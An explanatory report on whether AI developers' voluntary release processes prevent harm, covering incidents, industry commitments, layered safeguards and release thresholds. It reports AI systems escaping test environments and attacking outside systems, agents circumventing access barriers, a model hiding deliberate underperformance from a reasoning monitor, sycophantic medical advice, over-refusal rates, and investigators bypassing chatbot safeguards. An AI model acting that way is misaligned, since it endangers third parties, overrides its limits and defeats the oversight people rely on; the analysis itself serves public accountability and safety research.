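# Voluntary AI release processes as a response to harm, and whether they are adequate

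## What AI developers offer when their systems do harm

AI developers usually respond to harm by promising safer designs, more testing and closer work with governments, mostly voluntarily. One example is the testimony of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, 2026. In June, an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address. At the inquiry, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that OpenAI had added precautions to its training environments, now monitored its models live during tests, and would support mandatory disclosure of such incidents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*; KBC, *OpenAI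 admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

### The parts of the reply

The added precautions are a design change. Live monitoring counts as testing, as does OpenAI's ongoing review of its agents' test runs going back to November 2025. The remaining measures count as work with governments: a promise to notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information; a local taskforce; and support for a disclosure rule.

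The mix of measures varies from case to case. OpenAI relied almost entirely on design changes when it tightened what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. The company said it would restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenage users even when nothing suggests violent intent, and it promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

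A design change reaches every user at once, but mainly guards against the failures its designers anticipated. Testing finds failures that someone else must then fix. Reporting an incident to a government does not change the system, though it may let the victim fix a vulnerability or warn others.

Companies use a few terms in these replies, sometimes loosely. A *model* is the trained system itself, stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. A *product* is what people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that OpenAI builds around a model, with instructions, filters, age settings and monitoring. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model, and many products can use the same model, so "we have fixed it" may mean different things. The *release process* includes every step from design and testing through the decision to release to later monitoring and correction.

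A *harmful output* is text, an image, code or an action from an AI system that injures someone or helps someone cause injury. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a system from producing such outputs or acting on them. Developers limit who can use their models, train them to refuse harmful requests, and add *classifiers*, separate models that label requests or outputs as harmful or harmless.

Developers test models in two ways. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. If a model cannot help someone make a weapon, weak safeguards matter little for that risk. If it can, preventing that harm depends heavily on the safeguards, and developers use red-teaming to find out whether they can be bypassed.

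Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A *safety framework* is a policy a developer publishes in advance, stating which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it commits to do if it finds them. A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these frameworks as protocols for evaluating severe risks and reducing them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. A *system card* is the developer's own account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published when the model is released.

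### Four kinds of harm

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms, as Business Standard reported in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, and that newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention.

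That reply concerns the design of models that Wan did not use. The suspected mechanism is also difficult for safeguards to address. It is *sycophancy*, a system's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. A study in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 models endorsed a user's position 49 per cent more often than a human would. As Business Standard notes, this does not establish what caused Wan's death. But if the allegation is true, a classifier looking for malicious requests would have had little to detect, because a patient was asking about her own pills.

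In other cases the people harmed had not used the product. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at the secondary school, and then took their own life. OpenAI's safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it judged that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police, and it has asked a court to dismiss the suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

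Detection worked in this case. The families dispute the decision that followed, which red-teaming before release could not have settled. A process for this kind of harm needs people who read flagged accounts, a rule for when to call the police, and someone with the authority to make that decision.

Some users deliberately seek an AI system's help to do harm. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly posed as such a user in spring 2026 to test Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four platforms supplied information that could assist an attack, each in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards every time, but the investigators got past them with common bypassing techniques. The companies replied in writing, describing their work to strengthen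 safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO agreed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that the trials were too few for statistical significance and captured one point in time. These limits rule out ranking the four companies, but the results still undermine the claim that their safeguards stop a determined person.

The Medicare breach fits none of these descriptions, because no user asked for it. OpenAI says the model searched for answers during an evaluation and entered a system without permission. The larger case came in July 2026, when *agents* (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta called it "entirely foreseeable" because, he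 says, the test environment was flawed and exploitable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office counts at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has yet tested the allegations, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* points out.

As in earlier cases, OpenAI offered stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments, notices to affected organisations, and a promise to engage with the attorney general. Testing is normally a remedy, but this harm unusually happened while OpenAI was building and testing the models. A process that begins with deciding whether a model is ready for the public therefore begins too late to prevent such harm.

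### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The industry's standard list of promises dates from July 21, 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law requires. The full text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, has eight items:

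1. Red-team models, inside the company and with outside experts, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as biological and cyber attacks.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against theft and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Give users a way to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, for instance by watermarks.
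6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The voluntary commitments differ in how easily anyone could tell whether a company had broken them. It is easy to check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but hard to prove that it has failed to prioritise research. The Associated Press noted another gap on the day the commitments were announced, in a story that PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

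Where the first round of commitments mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Those items did not apply to a company whose next model only caught up with its rivals. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023. The text for that round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which was stricter for companies behind the frontier. It also added a requirement that red-teaming and information sharing be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Under either wording, the model-specific promises do not cover a small, cheap model, even if it harms its users.

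Moreover, the red-teaming promise applied to "major public releases". The third item covered unreleased models, but only to protect them from thieves and insiders. Nothing in the list specifically required developers to stop a model from breaking into someone else's computers during testing.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen organisations accepted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to addressing that problem. The signatories included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.ai from China. According to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), they agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life, including "as appropriate" before and during training. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and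 set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each would also explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

That last clause is by far the strongest in either document, but the surrounding text gives signatories discretion. They set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they say so publicly and give reasons.

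Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework, all of them signatories. In 2026 the emphasis shifted towards pre-release testing by government bodies, which in the United States takes place under voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September, several of the largest developers signed a new White House accord, which is also voluntary.

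### What would make such a process adequate

A voluntary release process should be judged by whether it reduces the harm, whether outsiders can confirm that the developer followed it, and whether the developer keeps following it when doing so hurts its business. A process can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. A developer may adopt a real safeguard that is poorly matched to the danger, or a well-matched one that outsiders can't verify. It may also drop an effective, verifiable safeguard when a competitor pulls ahead.

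GAO, an outside party, confirmed through testing that all four platforms had working safeguards, in the sense that refusals, removals or account suspensions occurred. But the safeguards did not reduce the risk enough, because GAO still obtained the attack plans.

Kwon, however, said in evidence in Sydney that live monitoring had let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, twelve weeks had passed between the breach and the email. If his account is right, the new process shortens the time in which damage can spread, though it evidently did not prevent the second break-in. But the alerts go to OpenAI, and outsiders have no obvious way to count those it does not report. The California dispute is partly about how much the company discloses. OpenAI describes its conduct since July as an "extensive and transparent effort", with a technical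 report and a separate independent one. According to the state's complaint, its reply to subpoenas consisted largely of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, thinks the confirmation problem is structural. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), he observes that the company runs the evaluation, picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and writes the framework. A company can also withdraw access that it granted voluntarily. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics. Belli argues that chatbots are even harder to study because only the user and the company see a conversation. GAO's work shows that he slightly overstates the difficulty, because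 anyone with an account can test a product. But an account does not let outsiders see how the company reviews a flagged user or decides to release a product.

Evidence about what companies would lose by keeping their promises is the scarcest, because a promise meets this test only when there is something to lose. On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson has said that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Google's decision is the best evidence of the three because the employees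 are unnamed and the spokesperson's "might" commits Anthropic to nothing, but the decision covers only one model, and only for now.

The Seoul text also allows a company whose new model crosses a threshold to revise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model. This would be hard to call a breach, and outsiders could confirm every step, but the process would have failed in the situation it was designed for.

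A costly decision also does not necessarily address the harm in question. Withholding a model from the public is expensive and fairly easy to confirm, and it keeps the model away from vulnerable users and would-be attackers. But it would not have protected Medicare, because OpenAI had not released the model that reached the Australian statistics. The same Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

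## Designing a model and product to prevent harmful outputs

A developer can guard against harmful outputs at several points, from choosing the text it trains the model on to deciding who can use the product. Each safeguard works better against some harms than others, and each has some drawback for legitimate users. The most detailed recent evidence on how these safeguards perform comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model the company released on September 3. Most of the figures are OpenAI's own, and many compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

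### Selecting the training data

A developer can remove texts that teach a dangerous skill before training starts, so the model never learns it. This mainly addresses misuse that depends on specialised knowledge, such as making a biological weapon. It would have done little for Bowen Wan, the epilepsy patient whose parents are suing OpenAI, because a model needs to know about epilepsy drugs to give good advice about them.

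*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removing texts about *dual-use* biology, which is useful for both legitimate research and weapons, from models' training data. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge, but their general abilities were unaffected. The researchers then tried to undo the effect by *fine-tuning* the models (training them further on a smaller set of texts). The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

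Filtering dangerous documents out of training data can make a model less useful to people such as vaccine researchers, who may need exactly what the developer removed, and a test of general ability could easily miss that loss. Filtering also fails if some dangerous documents slip through, or if the model can look up the missing information with a search tool. A good evaluation would therefore compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, both with and without search.

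Outsiders rarely get that comparison. OpenAI says it filtered Astra's training data, "including to reduce personal information", but gives little detail about what else it removed. When GAO looked at commercial developers in October 2024, those it met would not say how they curated their data, so GAO could not evaluate whether the curation worked.

### Training the model to refuse or redirect

Developers next train the model to handle risky requests, either by refusing or by giving a safer answer, such as encouraging a distressed teenager to talk to a parent or counsellor. This is more flexible than filtering because the model can respond to the whole conversation.

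The main drawback is *over-refusal*, when a system turns down a legitimate request. In OpenAI's biology tests, run without the model's other safeguards, safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% with Sol to 99.8% with Astra, and safe responses to dual-use requests rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. But refusals of benign requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. That rate is still low, but it matters to a biologist who uses the model all day.

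Refusal training fails when someone finds a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round the safeguards. On a fixed set of jailbreaks compiled by OpenAI, Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks and Astra refused 97.3%. The gap exaggerates the improvement, since OpenAI built the prompts to beat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks. These results don't predict how Astra will handle methods that nobody has invented yet. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous, costly upkeep.

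A vulnerable user poses a different problem, because often no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI tests for this with simulated users who react to the model's answers over a long conversation, and measures how many of the replies comply with its policies. This is a sensible way to look for sycophancy, but the tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and a patient who wants to cut her epilepsy medication does not clearly fit any of these. Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, compared with 57.0 for Sol. This small difference weakly supports OpenAI's statement, in response to the Wan lawsuit, that newer models handle urgent situations better.

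Training can also teach an agent to respect limits when, as in the Medicare breach, no user has asked for anything harmful. When OpenAI tested how models respond to a barrier such as an access-denied error, Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Astra's 19% in the first test came mostly from low-stakes situations with other controls switched off, but it is still far too high to rely on training alone.

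### Classifiers on requests and outputs

Developers typically use classifiers for narrow, severe dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, where they can describe in some detail what to block.

Classifiers use computing power, and they sometimes block innocent users. The first version of Anthropic's system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. Its system screens every exchange with a check of the model's internal activity that takes very little computation, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that takes more. It also evaluates each answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look innocent on their own.

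Anthropic paid people to attack successive versions of the system by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to a design that checked questions and answers together. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, no one found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

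These are strong results, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty programme did find such a method against an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The evidence supports the claim that the classifiers make an attack slow and laborious, but not that they make one impossible. It also does not support any claim about harms other than those weapons.

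### Limits on features

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to restrict what the product can do, as xAI did with image editing in its chatbot Grok. A developer can also require an agent to ask the user before it spends money or sends messages. These requests are inconvenient, and users who see too many may start approving them without reading them.

OpenAI tested such a confirmation rule in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. With Sol, the rule reduced harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases, and unauthorised transactions alone from 38.0% to 7.4%. With Astra, the overall reduction was much smaller, from 3.4% to 3.0%, because the model already produced fewer of these outcomes without the rule. OpenAI gives the rule to the agent as an instruction, so it works only if the agent follows it. A payment system that rejects any purchase without the user's click would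 not depend on the agent following instructions.

Developers can limit a model's reach in the same way before release. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It runs them inside isolated virtual machines on a network cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is the design change that most directly addresses the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents. It fails if the isolation has a hole, so the useful evidence is how often the models break out and how quickly OpenAI notices.

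### Protections for minors

OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. These rules cover sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, graphic violence, dangerous challenges and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The product also encourages breaks and gives parents some controls.

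When the system mistakes adults for teenagers, they lose access to legitimate material, and teenagers may lose useful information as well. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the adult rules. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol in all six categories of its tests for minors, but it ran those tests with the protections switched on, so they measure how the model treats users it has identified as minors. How well teenagers are protected also depends on what share of them the system correctly identifies. If it misses 200 out of 1,000, those 200 don't benefit from better behaviour under the teenage rules.

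### Limits on who gets access

Some skills are equally useful to attackers and defenders. A security engineer and a criminal may make the same request in the same words, which gives a classifier little basis for telling them apart, so the developer has to consider who is asking. With *staged access*, the developer opens a model, or its riskier functions, to a small vetted group first and to others later, if at all.

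OpenAI staged Astra's release by function. At launch the model could do defensive work such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Vetted security professionals can apply to the Daybreak programme. By August it had two tiers, and the higher one included a more advanced cybersecurity model, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026).

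OpenAI's figures show how much this limits unvetted defenders. Security teams often build a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders.

Vetting can fail too. OpenAI's list of threats includes stolen accounts, trusted users who go beyond their approved work, and attackers who spread individually harmless steps over several accounts. Completion rates don't measure these failures. To show that the programme works, OpenAI would also need to publish how often vetted accounts are misused.

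Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. On September 30, it withheld the model from the public and gave access first to trusted cyber defenders. It planned to add paying developers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, but set no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. The restricted phase ended 13 days later, on October 13, when Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In the Gemini app, only subscribers to two paid plans had access at first (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). By October 16, Google described the model as open to the public worldwide, following initial safety testing with government and cybersecurity teams, according to Okonji (2026), in *Google Opens Global Public Access to Gemini 4 Argon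 App*.

The two-week head start may have given defenders time to find and repair some flaws before attackers had the same tool. After that, protection depended on Argon's other safeguards. Google's statement, as Okonji reports it, doesn't include any test results or describe any changes Google made in response to the testing. Withholding Argon cost Google less than two weeks of general sales.

### Why the layers must be measured together

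No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers combine several and call this *defence in depth*. A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

Suppose that people send a system 1,000 harmful requests. The model's trained refusal misses 10% of them, so 100 get past it. A classifier then checks those 100, and in separate testing it has also missed 10% of harmful requests. If the two layers fail independently, the classifier stops 90 of the 100 and only 10 get through. If it misses exactly the same requests as the model, all 100 get through, and the second layer has added nothing. In general:

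Requests that get through = 1,000 × (share the first layer misses) × (share of *those* that the second layer misses)

Testing each layer on its own doesn't give the last number, which in this example can be anywhere from 0% to 100% even though each layer has a miss rate of 10%.

The arrangement of the layers also matters. Some systems use a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier screens every request, a better one examines only those the first flags, and the system blocks a request only if both flag it. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but harmful requests that the first classifier misses never reach the second.

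| Two layers that each miss 10% | Harmful requests that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Either can block, failures independent | 10 |
| Either can block, failures partly overlap (correlation of 0.5) | 55 |
| Either can block, both miss the same requests | 100 |
| Cascade in which both must flag, failures independent | 190 |

In the cascade, the first classifier misses 100 requests, and the second wrongly clears 90 of the 900 it receives. Anthropic and OpenAI both use cascades. Because the second classifier never receives the requests that the first one misses, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of an earlier version to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though it also flagged many innocent exchanges. OpenAI's cascade sits on top of the model's trained refusal, so the full system combines both arrangements.

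Layers also can't be assumed to fail independently when someone is attacking the system. An attacker keeps trying until a method gets past every layer, then reuses it. Layers built from similar models and training examples are likely to miss the same attacks. OpenAI tries to avoid this by training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, but only a test of the whole system can measure how many remain.

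SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran such a test on Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The model alone did much better in OpenAI's own biology tests, scoring 97% to 99.8%, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, so the gap does not show that the extra layers failed. SecureBio also noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers that get through vary widely in risk. Even so, a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figures for the model would have expected far fewer requests to be answered.

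Layers that guard against the model's own misbehaviour can fail together too. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In one experiment, it told models to deliberately underperform on a test and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break rules otherwise. But a model inclined to break rules despite its training might also conceal its reasoning, and then both the training and the monitor would have failed.

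### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a complete copy on their own computers. The developer can't filter that copy's prompts or responses, and it has no logs to monitor or accounts to suspend. It also can't recall the model. If it discovers a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

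Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers study it in full, and lets users keep their data private and keep using the model even if the company withdraws it. But the only safeguards that come with the weights are those built into them, and fine-tuning can remove trained refusals. Knowledge filtered out of the training data is harder to restore, so the results in *Deep Ignorance* are especially relevant here, although they hold only for the amount of retraining that the researchers tried. Filtering is less practical for cyber attacks than for biological weapons, because a model that can write and repair software already has many of the skills needed to attack it.

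A developer considering publication should therefore ask what the model could do with every removable safeguard gone. That makes capability evaluations and release thresholds more important than refusal rates. Open models also affect how well restrictions on closed models work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If they are right, restricting a closed model protects the public only to the extent that the model is more capable than the open alternatives.

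### What a credible design claim contains

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the headline claim that "GPT-6 Astra is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". This may well be true, but nobody could check the claim as written because it does not specify the scenarios or how often the model still fails. The overview also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better and makes fewer unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's general tests support that, but Astra made more unnecessary refusals than before in both OpenAI's and SecureBio's biology tests. In SecureBio's test, the share of benign requests that the system allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

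A credible claim includes the harm, a measured failure rate, the test conditions and the known gaps. SecureBio's result comes close. The harm is help with dangerous biology, and the failure rates are 17.1% for requests the system should have refused and 4.7% for those it should have allowed. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran the test with the safeguards on. The known gaps are that evasive answers counted as refusals and that the remaining answers varied in risk. A reader would still want to know how many requests SecureBio sent and whether its testers could adapt after each refusal.

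To its credit, OpenAI voluntarily discloses some gaps in its safeguards. Its monitoring for unauthorised actions does not cover Astra in one of its interfaces for software developers, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. These admissions make its other claims more useful, because a customer can avoid the uncovered interface or add its own protection.

The same standard applies to OpenAI's claim about newer models in the Wan case. To support it, the company could simulate long conversations with patients who want to stop taking a prescribed drug, and publish how often the current ChatGPT encourages them to stop or fails to advise them to see a doctor. It would also need to publish the same figure for the version Wan used, and name the illnesses and languages it had not tested.

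## Testing a model and deciding whether to release it

Before a release, a developer tests the model and its safeguards, and someone in the company decides whether the results are good enough. The full procedure has seven steps. The developer:

1. describes how the model could cause harm;
2. chooses tests for each kind of harm;
3. tries to draw out the most the model can do;
4. red-teams the safeguards;
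5. compares the results with a threshold;
6. decides whether to release the model; and
7. publishes a system card.

Companies commit to different parts of this in their safety frameworks. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks then in existence:

| Part of the framework | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
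| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out full capability | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability threshold that would trigger stronger ones. xAI has thresholds and relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, yet METR does not list it among the companies that commit to drawing out a model's full capability. That gap is serious because a capable model can score below a numerical threshold if its testers don't try hard enough.

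### Describing the harm and choosing tests

A *threat model* is a plausible account of how a system could lead to a particular harm, including who would use it, what they would ask for, and what else they would need. The most common threat models in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Some companies add persuasion or models that copy themselves to other servers.

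This first step largely determines which harms can block a release. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers novel ones. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research. Anthropic leaves less catastrophic harms to its usage policy and other work.

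Neither company's thresholds cover the kind of harm alleged in the Wan case, and a poor score on a medical test such as HealthBench would not cross any of those thresholds.

The developer then needs a test that stands in for the harm. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A developer can't test that directly by asking novices to make a weapon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and set it questions from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. A model could do well on the written questions and still be little use to someone whose experiment keeps failing, so several different tests give better evidence than a single score.

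### Drawing out capability and attacking the safeguards

In a capability evaluation, testers have to remove or bypass the model's refusals, which would otherwise hide its capabilities. They should also give the model the tools a capable attacker would have, let it try repeatedly, and improve their prompts when it fails. Developers call this *elicitation*. If testers do it badly, they underestimate the danger, and every later step relies on that underestimate.

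A model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High biology threshold. He raises sandbagging as a possible worry but has no evidence that it happened. The drop made no practical difference because OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway. For a model just below a threshold, the same uncertainty could affect which safeguards it gets.

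Red-teaming follows, with the safeguards switched back on. Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, to red-team continually, and to reward outsiders who find weaknesses. For models that could automate AI research, it sets a harder target, which is for its own red team to be better at finding possible jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programmes combined. This target is useful because Anthropic can compare the two groups. Until Anthropic reaches it, an internal test that finds no jailbreaks offers limited reassurance, because outsiders may be better at finding them.

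### Comparing results with a threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, for example, a model would be Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

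OpenAI can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must show that its safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress became twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. If a measure of progress normally grows 9-fold in a year, at double speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), which is two years of growth in one. But Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and careful people could reach different estimates. The company acknowledges it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

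Test results near a threshold are often ambiguous, so it matters whether the developer errs on the side of caution. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Because of that doubt, it delayed the model and told the US administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing a model over cyber risks.

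This was the cautious way to read an uncertain result. A company that waited for proof of Critical capability could have continued developing the model without the required protections. Still, the delay was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its large paused training run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It released Astra, by then confirmed as Critical, on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. The framework's highest threshold delayed the release and changed its conditions but did not prevent it.

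### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic organises its decisions around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

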